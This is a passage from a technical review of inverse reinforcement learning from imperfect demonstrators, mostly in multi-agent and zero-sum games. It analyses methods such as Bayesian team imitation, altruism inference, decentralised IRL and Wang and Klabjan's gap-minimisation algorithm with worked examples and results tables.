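As already noted, a wrong temperature is the only error in the model that leaves the full ranking of policies intact, but such yes-or-no results do not distinguish a slight misranking from a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. They call a behavioural model ε-robust to another if an observer who assumes the first and sees data from the second always infers a reward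 within ε of the true one. Their definition also requires the first model to identify the reward to within ε when it is correct, and the second to produce no policy that is impossible under the first.

This distance is easy to work out for the two-stakes example if the two choices alternate. The table assumes unlimited data and an observer who expects a softmax demonstrator with a temperature of 1.

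| Demonstrator | Error rate, cheap and costly | Inferred costs | Best actions identified | Distance from true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 27% and 0.005% | 1 and 10 | Both | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 2 | 38% and 0.7% | 0.5 and 5 | Both | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 10% and 10% | 2.2 and 2.2 | Both | 0.34 |
| Biased at the cheap choice | 60% and 10% | −0.4 and 2.2 | Costly only | 0.14 |

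The observer infers one best action wrongly from the biased demonstrator and all of them correctly from the epsilon-greedy one. The inferred reward is still closer to the true one with the biased demonstrator, because the choice that the observer gets wrong matters little. With 100 alternating choices, only one of which carries a substantial penalty, the same 10% error rate would put the inferred reward about 0.67 from the true one. An observer who only wants to play optimally in the same environment loses nothing by this, but one who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about is badly misled.

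In 2022, Hong and colleagues studied sensitivity to a wrong behavioural model, using the ordinary numerical distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate object to that distance. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that many of the 2022 results depend on a condition called strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues leave open whether that condition usually holds.

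### Small errors that do large damage

Ramachandran and Amir ended their paper by asking how robust an inferred reward would be if the transition probabilities were different for the learner. Skalse and Abate warn about slightly wrong transition probabilities and discount factors, and they extend this warning from the three standard behavioural models to nearly any natural one.

Potential shaping explains why the discount factor matters so much. An observer who assumes a discount factor of γ′ can't tell a reward from the same reward plus γ′Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), for any function Φ. If the demonstrator's real discount factor is γ, the added term can change which behaviour is optimal, because it equals proper shaping plus (γ′ − γ)Φ(next state), a bonus for reaching states where Φ is large. With γ′ = 0.91 and γ = 0.90, the bonus is only a hundredth of Φ, but it can be arbitrarily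 large because the behaviour doesn't limit the size of Φ.

Wrong estimates of transition probabilities cause a similar problem when rewards may depend on the next state. Suppose the observer believes that an action leads to square X or square Y with equal probability. Adding 400 to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 400 for reaching Y then leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the observer can't use the agent's behaviour to rule out this change. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the change raises the expected reward by 8 every time the agent takes the action. In a game, the opponent's policy helps determine the next state, so a wrong estimate of that policy can have the same effect.

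In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct parameters would yield nearly correct optimal policies, but left the question to later work. Their 2024 analysis concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. These errors are worst cases among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well, and a prior can exclude many of them. A Gaussian prior, for instance, makes a huge Φ improbable. Skalse and Abate also note that their result for discounting no longer holds if the observer knows that only a single transition carries any reward. But this protection comes entirely from the prior, not from the observed behaviour.

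Making the behavioural model more realistic reduces the mismatch. Some researchers add known biases by hand, and others try to learn the model from data. A third option is to assume a limit on how suboptimal the demonstrator is and use no likelihood. Bergerson found that modelling specific biases had worked for single agents, and that modelling agents' beliefs about one another had shown promising early results in games.

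### Teams whose members have different targets

Some apparent errors are sensible moves towards a target the observer can't see. Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, model teamwork this way. In their Movers task, a person, Alice, and a robot, Rob, must carry boxes to a flag on a 7 × 7 grid, and lifting a box takes both of them. If Alice heads for one box and Rob for another, the team wastes time, although each is acting reasonably. An observer who ignored their targets would see Alice go different ways from the same position and would have to call some of these moves random.

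The Bayesian Team Imitation Learner gives each team member a hidden mental state, here the box or drop-off point the member is aiming for. This state can change at any step. Each member has a policy that depends on both the visible situation and the mental state, and a set of probabilities for switching between mental states. All these probabilities have Dirichlet priors, which act like imaginary counts added to the observed ones.

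Human annotators can label the mental states in only part of the data, so the algorithm alternates between two calculations. It first uses the current policies, and what happened before and after each unlabelled step, to estimate the probability of each mental state at that step. It then updates the policies and switching probabilities, counting each possible mental state in proportion to its estimated probability. The computation per step grows as the number of mental states raised to twice the number of team members. Movers has five mental states and two team members, so its computation per step scales with 5⁴, or 625.

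The method recovers policies and mental states but no reward. It does not model an individual's slips, so if Alice aims for the left-hand box and accidentally steps right, the step becomes part of her learned policy. The method explains suboptimality as misalignment between team members.

Seo and Unhelkar first tested it on simulated teams whose members chose actions by a softmax rule. If a step counts as suboptimal when the members' targets conflict, 49% of the training data for Movers was suboptimal. The share was 7% for Cleanup, where members can each carry a bag alone and only need to avoid choosing the same one. The table gives the error in Alice's learned policy as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Every method except the random one was given the rules for how mental states change and 20 fully labelled demonstrations.

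| Method | Movers | Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Behavioural cloning (direct copying of actions) | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Multi-agent GAIL | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Bayesian Team Imitation Learner | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| The same, with 180 unlabelled demonstrations added | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On equal data, the Bayesian method's advantage is clear in Movers but slight in Cleanup, where copying Rob's actions worked a little better (0.17 against 0.19). Most of the gain in Cleanup comes from the unlabelled demonstrations, which the other methods could not use. When the Bayesian method also had to learn how mental states change, its policies were about as accurate, but with the unlabelled data it misidentified Alice's target in 30% of steps in Movers and 42% in Cleanup, up from 15% and 9%.

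A second experiment recorded 33 people working with a software-controlled robot partner. The interface regularly prompted participants to mark their destination, and these answers served as labels for their true mental states. With labels for all the training data, the method misidentified the participants' targets in 14% of steps in Movers and 30% in Cleanup, compared with 72% and 77% for random guessing. With labels for only a fifth of the data, the figures were 20% and 42%. Only 17% of the human data for Movers and 7% for Cleanup was suboptimal, so the simulated experiment remains the hardest test.

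### Separating what players want from how they treat others

A player who gives up reward to help or hurt someone else can also look irrational. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat such behaviour as part of the player's objective. Each player i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ and an altruism level λᵢ, and in a group of n players it pursues

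Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average intrinsic reward of the other n − 1 players).

A selfish player has λ = 0. At λ = 1 the player values the others' average welfare as much as its own, and at λ = −1 it values harming them as much as helping itself. If every player in a group has λ = −1, the game is zero-sum.

Observing one group generally isn't enough to separate a player's intrinsic reward from their altruism. A chef who keeps walking to the pot may like cooking or may want to obstruct a colleague. Watching the same chef with a different colleague helps, because the effect of altruism changes with the partner's reward while the intrinsic reward stays the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each player appears in two groups that behave differently enough, the altruism levels are exactly identifiable and the intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to a constant. Adding one player to the original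 n is enough to form such groups.

The proof assumes unlimited data from a quantal response equilibrium, a variant of Nash equilibrium in which every player responds to the others with softmax errors. It also assumes that players know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each player is equally altruistic toward all partners.

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two ways to compute a posterior from real demonstrations. Their direct method extends the softmax likelihood to games and averages over the unknown temperature, but it has to solve for an equilibrium under every reward it tries. Their policy-based method first infers a range of plausible policies from the recorded actions. It then weights each reward by exp(−c × gap), where the gap measures how far those policies are from equilibrium under that reward, and c sets how strictly the observer expects good play. One version of the gap compares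 each player's policy with its softmax response to the others. This version can be computed from the values of the observed policies alone, without solving for an equilibrium.

Villin and Dimitrakakis present the policy-based method as free of assumptions about behaviour, but the gap still depends on the softmax model, because it is zero only when the policies form a softmax equilibrium. For the epsilon-greedy demonstrator with stakes of 1 and 10, the gap would again be zero under a reward function that makes the two stakes equal, so the method would favour the same wrong answer. A lower c makes the posterior less confident without changing which reward fits best. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether such gaps capture human irrationality.

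All demonstrations in the experiments came from softmax equilibria, and the Bayesian methods were not given the temperature. The main test used random three-player games with 512 states. The players were drawn from a pool of four, which allowed four possible groups. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. The table gives the error in the inferred altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

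| Method | Four groups | One group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-based, softmax-response gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-based, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct softmax likelihood | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning | – | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | – | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted the last two methods from earlier work to fit the altruism model but not several groups, so the fair comparison for them is in the one-group column. There the direct likelihood did best by a wide margin, though the data matched its error model exactly. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its accuracy fell with more recordings. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that equilibria become harder to fit to larger datasets.

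They also tested whether the inferred rewards could produce a more helpful partner than any chef in the data. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a kitchen with 3,420 states. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Each method inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, and an artificial partner then used those rewards with altruism levels from −8 to 8. The researchers compared the remaining chef's return with what that chef would earn beside a partner who knew the true rewards. On the same scale as before, the policy-based method's error was 0.025 with recordings of all three pairs and 0.330 with recordings of only one.

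Multi-agent marginal Q-learning had an error of 0.450. Making the partner more altruistic did not raise the chef's return and sometimes lowered it, because the partner relied on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

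## Decentralised inference, one player at a time

Solving for an equilibrium under every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, but an observer who already knows every player's policy can avoid it. Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, showed how to do this for general-sum games. The game splits into separate problems, each with one player's reward as the unknown. Each problem is much like the single-agent one that Ng and Russell formulated. Reddy and colleagues assume that the players are rational and in a Nash equilibrium, and they treat a team that shares one reward as a special case.

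### One problem per player

A Nash equilibrium sets one condition per player, and each condition involves only that player's reward. To check a player's condition, the observer treats the other players as part of the environment. For example, if moving west takes player A to a goal unless B stands in the way, and B stands there 30% of the time, the observer treats west as a move that works for A 70% of the time.

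With more players, the observer averages over everything the others might do. The probability that player k's action a leads from state s to state t becomes

Pₖ(t | s, a) = Σ P(t | s, a, b) × (the product of the other players' probabilities of playing b in s),

where b stands for one combination of the others' actions and the sum runs over all of them. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* uses the same product. It is correct only if the players choose independently once they see the state. Two defenders who always run to the same side, left half the time and right half the time, never split up, but the product gives them a 50% chance of doing so.

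For two players and rewards that depend only on the state, the conditions closely resemble those of the zero-sum soccer program:

(G − G(A=i)) (I − γG)⁻¹ rᴬ ≥ 0 for every action i of player A,

(G − G(B=j)) (I − γG)⁻¹ rᴮ ≥ 0 for every action j of player B.

The matrices are the same as before, but each player now has its own reward vector. The second inequality is reversed because B now tries to maximise its own reward, whereas in the zero-sum program it tried to minimise A's. For the 800-state soccer game, this gives two problems, each with 800 unknowns and 4,000 inequalities.

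Inferring each player's rewards separately loses no information in a general-sum game, because the two reward vectors need not be related. In a zero-sum game, it ignores the fact that one vector is the negative of the other, which may partly explain why single-agent inference did worse in every comparison in the soccer contest.

The split doesn't make the inequalities any more tolerant: a single slip still excludes the true reward.

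### Alternating between equilibria and rewards

A search that scores rewards can be more forgiving than a set of strict inequalities. Wang and Klabjan describe the search in Reddy and colleagues' method, restated for zero-sum games, as a loop with two steps:

1. Compute equilibrium policies for the current reward and add them to a stored set.
2. Find the reward under which the demonstrated policies compare best with all the stored ones, and return to step 1.

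Write f̂ and ĝ for the demonstrated policies of the two players, and fⱼ and gⱼ for the j-th stored pair. As before, v is the first player's expected return. Step 2 maximises

average over j of [ p(v(f̂, ĝ) − v(fⱼ, ĝ)) + p(v(f̂, gⱼ) − v(f̂, ĝ)) ] − φ(R),

summed over states. The first term replaces the first player's demonstrated policy with a stored one, while the second player keeps playing as demonstrated. It is positive if the demonstrated policy does better. The second term makes the same comparison for the second player, who wants v to be low. The last term, φ(R), penalises rewards that the observer considers implausible.

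The scoring function p treats gains and losses differently:

p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0.

If a demonstrator beats one stored policy by 1 and loses to another by 1, the total is −1 rather than 0, so a win over a bad policy can't fully offset an equal loss to a good one. This heavier weight on losses suits the assumption that the demonstrators are optimal, since an optimal player should never lose such a comparison. But the penalty is finite, so a reward under which the demonstrator sometimes errs remains a candidate.

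Calculating v(f̂, ĝ) requires a policy for every state, including states that the recording never reaches. The method therefore uses a recorded action only for the first step of each simulated run and takes all later actions from the most recently computed equilibrium policies. The value lost through a mistake then depends on how those policies would continue, and if the current reward is wrong, they have been computed for the wrong goals.

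Reddy and colleagues tried their method on two-player games on a 3 × 3 grid. Each player had its own rewards, which led it to avoid certain cells and head for others. Two players on nine cells have at most 81 joint positions, so computing an equilibrium at every round takes little computation. Because the method assumes optimal play, these games illustrate how it splits the inference into separate problems, but not whether it can tolerate mistakes.

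### Why the answer can oscillate

The hypothetical two-square demonstrator shows what the loop can do with imperfect play. The squares are again worth 1 and 0, the demonstrator takes the worse one with probability e, and the observer only has to decide which square is worth 1. Suppose a share q of the stored policies always take the better square and the rest always take the worse one.

If the observer has the order right, the demonstrator earns 1 − e. That is e less than a good stored policy and 1 − e more than a bad one, so the score is

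(1 − q)(1 − e) − 2qe.

If the observer has the order wrong, the demonstrator appears to earn only e. It now beats the policies that are really good by e and loses to the really bad ones by 1 − e, so the score is

qe − 2(1 − q)(1 − e).

The right order scores higher only while q < 1 − e. With a perfect demonstrator, this holds as long as the set contains at least one bad policy. With a 10% error rate, it holds while good policies make up less than 90% of the set.

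The loop pushes q past this limit, because every time the observer finds the right order, step 1 computes the best policy for it and adds another good policy to the set. Suppose the first guess was wrong, so the set begins with one bad policy. At a 10% error rate, the observer then gets the order right until the set contains ten good policies. At that point q is 10/11, or about 91%, and the observer picks the wrong order. This adds a bad policy and lowers q to 10/12, so the observer gets the order right again until q next passes the limit.

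| Error rate | Limit on q | Good policies stored at first flip | Share of wrong answers in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 20 | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 20% | 80% | 5 | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 2 | 40% |

In the long run, the stored set reproduces the demonstrator's mixture of good and bad choices. Running the loop longer doesn't settle the answer, and an observer who stops at an unlucky moment gets the order backwards. Taking the majority answer over many rounds would fix this example, as long as the error rate stays below 50%.

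Doubling the losses changes both scores, but they still cross at q = 1 − e, so the limit stays the same. The doubling matters if the observer may also conclude that the squares are equally valuable, a constant reward that always scores zero. At a 10% error rate, both orders score below zero when q is between about 82% and 95%, so the constant reward scores highest. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so step 1 could then add either kind. A suitable φ(R) can rule out the constant reward, but it can't help the observer determine which square is better unless it already contains that information.

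### How one player's errors reach the others

Treating the other players as part of the environment means treating their mistakes as part of it too. Whether this causes problems depends on what each player expected the others to do.

Suppose A can take a safe 0.05 points or shoot at a goal worth 1, and a competent B would always block the shot. A expects B to be competent, so A always takes the safe points. But the recorded B fails to block 10% of the time, so a shot would have earned 0.1 on average. An observer who treats B's recorded policy as fixed can explain A's choice as optimal only if the safe option is worth at least 0.1, twice its true value. If B fails 40% of the time, the inferred value rises to at least 0.4. A played its equilibrium strategy, but the observer overestimates how much A values the safe option because B made mistakes.

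If A has noticed the slips and always shoots, the true reward explains this choice given B's recorded policy. Fixing the other players' recorded policies is therefore appropriate when the demonstrators had adapted to one another's weaknesses, but not when they had prepared for stronger opponents.

The effect grows with the number of players. If three other players each slip independently on 10% of steps, all three make their intended moves on only 73% of steps. A must also have known about those slips for the observer's version of the problem to match the one A was solving.

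In the zero-sum loop, where one reward function has to explain both players, errors spread more directly. For example, A might always play paper and B always play rock in rock-paper-scissors. The stored equilibrium policies choose each move a third of the time and break even on average against any opponent. Under the true rules, A does better than the stored policy by 1 and B does worse by 1. Shortfalls count double, so the total score is 1 − 2 = −1. If wins and losses were swapped, A would do worse by 1 and B better by 1, again for a total of −1, so the observer has no reason to prefer the true rules to the reversed ones. Scoring A alone gives 1 for the true rules and −2 for the reversed ones, which correctly favours the true rules. Scoring B alone gives the opposite result. Here separate inference would keep B's mistake from distorting the reward inferred for A.

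Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) also note that dependence on the other players makes multi-agent IRL difficult. For each agent, the environment keeps changing as the others change their behaviour, and the variance grows with the number of agents. Their method, Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations (MAMQL), learns a separate estimate of action values for each agent, averaged over the other agents' policies. It allows for errors by assuming softmax choices, but the others' errors still affect each agent's estimate through the averaging. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted this method for their altruism experiments, where the demonstrators also made softmax errors, so those results don't show how it copes with other kinds of error.

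### Decentralised execution in human–robot teams

Decentralised inference means estimating each player's reward separately. "Decentralised" can also describe execution, where each agent, once trained, chooses its actions using only its own observations. A method can have either property without the other.

*Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) combines decentralised execution with joint inference. It extends adversarial IRL (AIRL), which obtains a reward from a discriminator, to a person and a robot working together. It models them as a decentralised Markov decision process in which each agent sees only its local state, the two local states together make up the full state, and both agents pursue a common reward.

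Training uses the full state, but each policy receives only its own agent's local state. In each round, the current policies generate joint behaviour, and the discriminator learns to distinguish it from the recorded teamwork. The discriminator's output gives the new reward, which both policies then train on, while a single network estimates the value of the full state. After training, the robot runs one of the two policies.

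The difference matters because a robot can't see everything its partner can. Seo and Unhelkar's team method also learns a separate policy for each member, but Sengadu Suresh and colleagues object that those policies aren't fully decentralised because they take the state of the whole task as input.

Their first experiment was a simulation in which a robot arm feeds a person, who moves towards the spoon. Touching the person anywhere except the mouth counts as an adverse interaction. The demonstrations came from a trained reinforcement learning model. The baselines were MA-AIRL, a multi-agent version of AIRL that models the task as a Markov game, and Co-GAIL, a version of GAIL for human–robot teams. Both produce policies that rely on the full state. To simulate imperfect sensors, the researchers added an offset of 0.1 to the person's state when they deployed the trained policies. The table shows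 averages over 100 episodes.

| Policy | Steps to finish | Adverse interactions | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The differences between Dec-AIRL and the baselines in reward and adverse interactions are statistically significant. But the researchers added the offset to the robot's observations of the person after training, not to the demonstrations, and they report only one offset. The baselines had also learned to rely on information about the person that the robot could no longer observe accurately. The experiment is good evidence for training a robot on the information it will actually have, but it doesn't measure how much a demonstrator's mistakes affect the inferred reward.

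The second experiment used video recordings of four pairs of people sorting artificial onions on a conveyor, putting blemished ones in a bin and returning good ones. Each pair sorted ten batches of ten, which produced about 25,000 joint state–action pairs. Software labelled the states, actions and blemishes from the video, with some errors. Here an adverse interaction means both workers reaching for the table at once, either to pick up an onion or to put one back. Over 2,304 states, the best policies from Dec-AIRL caused 27 adverse interactions, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL.

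One such collision shows why hidden information matters. The robot, using the MA-AIRL policy, classified the person's onion as blemished from its side and predicted that the person would throw it away. The person saw no blemish and put the onion back just as the robot was returning its own.

The researchers then had a physical robot sort onions alongside lab members for five sessions of ten onions per method. With Dec-AIRL, the team removed an average of three of the four blemished onions per session, compared with three of five with MA-AIRL. The team also threw away two good onions with each method. Both the test and the difference between the methods were small. Pairs of people removed all the blemished onions but still threw away one good onion in ten.

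These recordings contain real errors in both the sorting and the labels. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues varied the amount of training data but not the rate of either kind of error, so the results don't show how quickly performance would fall as errors became more common. They model the people as fully rational and suggest modelling limited rationality in future work.

### Noisy recordings of competent players

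Noise in the recording is a different problem from mistakes by the players, since a camera can misplace a car by a metre even when the driver makes no mistakes. In *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) use noisy, incomplete recordings to infer the costs that players are trying to minimise. They model the players as a group in a feedback Nash equilibrium, in which everyone keeps reacting to the current state. Their algorithm adjusts the estimated costs step by step to reduce a loss, using an approximate gradient because the exact one is hard to obtain.

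When the players did react in this way, the method was more robust than a baseline that assumed an open-loop game, in which players commit to their whole sequence of moves in advance. Bergerson's review also lists the feedback Nash equilibrium among the models that perform well. But Li and colleagues report this robustness for data from players in equilibrium, and a better model of the camera would not explain why a driver swerved by mistake.

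## Comparing experts with equilibrium play: the Wang and Klabjan method

Wang and Klabjan assume only that the experts played reasonably well, without modelling their mistakes. They look for the reward under which the experts lost the least by not playing an equilibrium. This assumption is easier to defend in complicated games, where, as Bergerson argues, several players' departures from optimal play can amplify one another.

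The method applies to two-player zero-sum games in which the reward depends only on the state. The observer knows the transition probabilities and has a set of observations, each consisting of a state and both players' actions there. The observations needn't be consecutive or come from the same match.

### From the equilibrium inequality to an objective

Let F and G be equilibrium policies under a candidate reward R, and let f̂ and ĝ be the two experts' policies. As before, v is the first player's expected return. Since neither player gains by abandoning an equilibrium,

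v(F, ĝ) ≥ v(F, G) ≥ v(f̂, G).

An expert who faces an equilibrium opponent therefore does no better than the equilibrium value, v(F, G). The first expert falls short of it by v(F, G) − v(f̂, G). The second expert wants v to be low, so its shortfall is v(F, ĝ) − v(F, G). When the two shortfalls are added, the equilibrium value cancels:

gap(R) = v(F, ĝ) − v(f̂, G).

Suppose the equilibrium value is 2, the first expert earns 1.7 against G, and F earns 2.4 against the second expert. The experts' shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to a gap of 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7. Wang and Klabjan choose the reward that minimises this gap, averaged over states.

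The gap can't fall below zero, but it doesn't have to reach zero. In the soccer example, the quadratic program ruled out the true reward because a player slipped north instead of moving west 10% of the time. In Wang and Klabjan's method, those slips add only 0.036 to the gap, which is their average loss of 0.04 discounted by one step. If the player slipped 40% of the time, the slips would add 0.144. The true reward remains a candidate in both cases, and it is chosen if every other candidate gives a larger gap, as in the two-square example.

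However, the minimisation is not guaranteed to select it. The minimisation favours rewards under which the experts' mistakes lose little value, and a reward that makes north and west equally good removes this shortfall entirely. The same reward must also account for play in all the other states, which limits this tendency, as does a penalty term, described below, that discourages nearly constant rewards.

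The two players stay coupled because a single reward function determines both shortfalls. Raising the reward of a state that the first expert often reaches makes that expert look better and the second look worse for letting play get there. The decentralised method also scores both players under one reward in zero-sum games, but tests each player against the other's recorded policy. Wang and Klabjan test each expert against an equilibrium opponent, so one expert's mistakes do not change how the other's moves are scored.

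In the earlier blocked-shot example, B sometimes failed to block, which led a decentralised observer to overestimate the safe option that A had chosen. If B plays its equilibrium strategy, shooting earns nothing, so A's choice has no shortfall under the true reward.

### Mistakes that an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish

B's failure to block has no shortfall in that example either, because A never shoots at equilibrium. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock also has a shortfall of zero, since every move does equally well against an equilibrium opponent. The gap therefore misses mistakes that only a more opportunistic opponent would exploit. It can also depend on which equilibrium the observer computes, because a mistake that does worse against one equilibrium may not do worse against another of equal value.

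Exploitability, a stricter measure, is the sum of the most that each player could gain by changing policy while the other keeps playing as recorded. In the blocked-shot example, A could earn 0.1 instead of 0.05 by shooting at the careless B, so exploitability is 0.05 even though the gap is zero. In a zero-sum game the gap never exceeds exploitability, because A's best policy against ĝ does at least as well as F.

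In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) choose the parameters of a game's payoffs to minimise exploitability. They frame this as a contest in which one side picks parameters and the other picks the most profitable deviations. This avoids computing an equilibrium for every candidate reward, and they prove that standard gradient methods solve the problem in polynomial time for all finite Markov games. But they assume the observed play is an equilibrium, or a sample from one, for some choice of parameters. They must also exclude the zero-payoff game, which they do by restricting payoffs to a family chosen in advance.

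Another option is to bring back a model of the errors. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) assumes that the players of a zero-sum game are in a quantal response equilibrium, with softmax errors on both sides, and derives conditions under which the observer can identify the rewards. Wang and Klabjan need no such model, but they prove nothing about when the reward with the smallest gap is the true one.

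A reward that fits the recorded match perfectly may still be a poor guide to other matches. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with softmax errors. It proves that in some of these games, no number of observations of the follower's response to one fixed leader policy can guarantee a nearly optimal leader. The leader has to try several policies to learn what the follower wants. Wang and Klabjan's observer can't vary the opponents in this way, because it has only recordings.

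### Alternating between policies and rewards

The gap depends on equilibrium policies, which change whenever the reward changes. Wang and Klabjan's Algorithm 1 therefore trains three neural networks together, one for the reward and one for each player's equilibrium policy. It repeats three operations, listed here with the settings from their experiments.

1. **Policy step.** At every iteration, adjust both policies towards an equilibrium under the current reward.
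2. **Equilibrium check.** Every 1,000 iterations, estimate each policy's return against an opponent trained to beat it. If the two returns are within 3 of each other, go on to the reward step. Otherwise, continue with policy steps alone.
3. **Reward step.** Update the reward network 20 times, each time using 64 recorded observations, to reduce the gap plus a penalty term.

A full run lasts 500,000 iterations, so it includes 500 checks and at most 10,000 reward updates. The reward step holds the policies fixed. It lowers the reward of states reached when F plays against the second expert, and raises the reward of states reached when the first expert plays against G. Later policy steps then adapt the policies to the new reward.

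The check helps ensure that the inequality behind the objective holds. If the current g were a weak player under the current reward, the first expert could beat it by more than the equilibrium value. The estimated gap could then be negative, and the reward step would favour rewards that the policies hadn't yet learned to play well under. In an exact equilibrium, both returns in the check equal the value of the game. Allowing a difference of 3 leaves room for some imprecision. At a discount factor of 0.9, that difference corresponds to an advantage of 0.3 per step over a long game. For comparison, the penalty term pushes the standard deviation of the rewards towards about 2.2.

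The opponents in the check are neural networks that may not have found the best response. If an opponent does not exploit a weakness in the policy, the policy looks closer to equilibrium than it is, so the true difference may be larger than the estimate.

### Letting the expert act only once

Like the decentralised method, Wang and Klabjan's handles gaps in the recording by using the expert's action only at the first step of each simulated run. Each run starts from a recorded state, where the first expert takes its recorded action and G chooses the opponent's. F and G then play the remaining steps. A second simulation does the same for the other expert. Each run lasts 50 steps, by which point discounting has reduced the weight of a reward to about half a percent of its original value.

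The simulation thus measures the loss from one recorded move when perfect play follows. Wang and Klabjan argue that limiting this loss also limits the loss over a whole game. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the expert's average loss per move is at most 0.1 in every state, its total discounted loss is at most 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which is 1.

That bound requires a small loss in every state, whereas the algorithm minimises an average over recorded states. The loss over a whole game is a sum of single-move losses, weighted by how often the expert would reach each state against an equilibrium opponent. The recorded states come from play against another expert. Suppose a player loses 2 per move in corners and nothing elsewhere, but recorded opponents rarely force it into a corner, so corners make up only 1% of the observations. The average loss per recorded move is 0.02. If an equilibrium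 opponent kept the player in corners half the time, the average would be 1.

Wang and Klabjan assume that the experts would have played well wherever the recording doesn't show their actions. They build this assumption into the objective by minimising over all expert policies consistent with the recording, and approximate that minimum by using F and G in place of the missing actions.

### Ruling out the zero reward

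Halving every reward halves the gap, so minimising the gap alone would shrink the reward towards zero. Wang and Klabjan's penalty term, or regulariser, is meant to prevent this.

They designed it for their test game, in which two predators chase two prey on a 5 × 5 grid. The predators' true reward is the negative of one distance: that between the prey farthest from any predator and the predator nearest to it. The regulariser uses a simpler quantity, the average of the four distances between a predator and a prey:

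φ = 0.25 × [ cov(R, average distance) + |mean of R| + |variance of R − 5| ].

The covariance term favours rewards that fall as the average distance grows. The other two terms push the mean towards zero and the variance towards 5, which sets the scale. Before the main training, Wang and Klabjan train the reward network for 5,000 iterations on the regulariser alone. A straight-line function of average distance minimises φ, so the search for a reward starts roughly there.

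The regulariser penalises a zero reward but doesn't rule it out. A zero reward has no gap and no variance, so its total is just the variance penalty, 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. If the experts play badly enough, the true reward can have a total above 1.25. Even so, gradient training that starts from a reward with a variance near 5 may never reach the zero reward.

### How much the regulariser gives away

From the regulariser, the observer learns that distances matter, that predators want them short, and how large the rewards should be. The networks also receive the horizontal and vertical offsets between every predator and every prey as inputs, so they don't have to compute these from the coordinates. They mainly need to learn how the four distances combine.

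That remaining part does matter. Suppose the prey are in opposite corners with a predator on each. The four distances are 0, 0, 8 and 8, so the average is 4, but the true reward is 0, the best the predators can get. If both predators are in the centre instead, all four distances are 4, so the average is still 4 but the true reward is −4.

Wang and Klabjan anticipate the objection that their prior knowledge was too strong. In reply, they examine the policies at iteration 20,000. Both were already close to equilibrium under the current reward, but the reward had barely been trained on the demonstrations, with at most 400 of its eventual 10,000 updates complete. At that point, the prey moved to two opposite corners and stayed there, while the predators stayed on the diagonal between them. By the end of training, the predators pursued the prey in a coordinated way and the prey kept away from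 them.

The early behaviour is what we would expect if the reward depended on the average distance. On this grid, any square's distances to two opposite corners add up to 8, so prey in those corners keep the average at 4 wherever the predators go. Predators at the centre can keep the average from exceeding 4, because no square is farther than that from the centre. Under the true reward, the same corners are a very bad choice for the prey, since each predator can walk to one of them and reduce the relevant distance to zero.

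The reply therefore shows that the regulariser alone leads to the wrong strategy and that the demonstrations corrected it. Wang and Klabjan also credit their success to the objective rather than to the prior knowledge. The early policies can't support that conclusion for the reward function, because the average distance and the true reward both depend on the same four distances, and bringing everyone closer together usually improves both. A reward function that reflected only the regulariser could already correlate with the true one. Comparing the correlation before and after the main training would separate the two contributions, as would a run without the covariance term. Wang and Klabjan took the idea for this term from Lin and colleagues' soccer experiments, which had already shown how much a prior can contribute.

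### Training against an opponent that learns the best response

Algorithm 2 carries out the policy step. To find F, it trains a policy f against an opponent g that keeps learning the best response to f. A second run with the roles reversed finds G, so the method maintains two policies and a separate opponent for each.

Both sides learn by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change a policy. In every 100 iterations, the opponent gets 90 updates and the policy gets 10. The opponent's learning rate is also three times the policy's, and for the first 5,000 of every 50,000 iterations only the opponent learns.

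The uneven schedule is meant to stop the two sides from cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if a policy plays too much rock, its opponent learns to play paper, the policy switches to scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and so on. If the opponent adapts almost at once, any predictable habit loses points immediately, and small changes to the policy gradually remove it.

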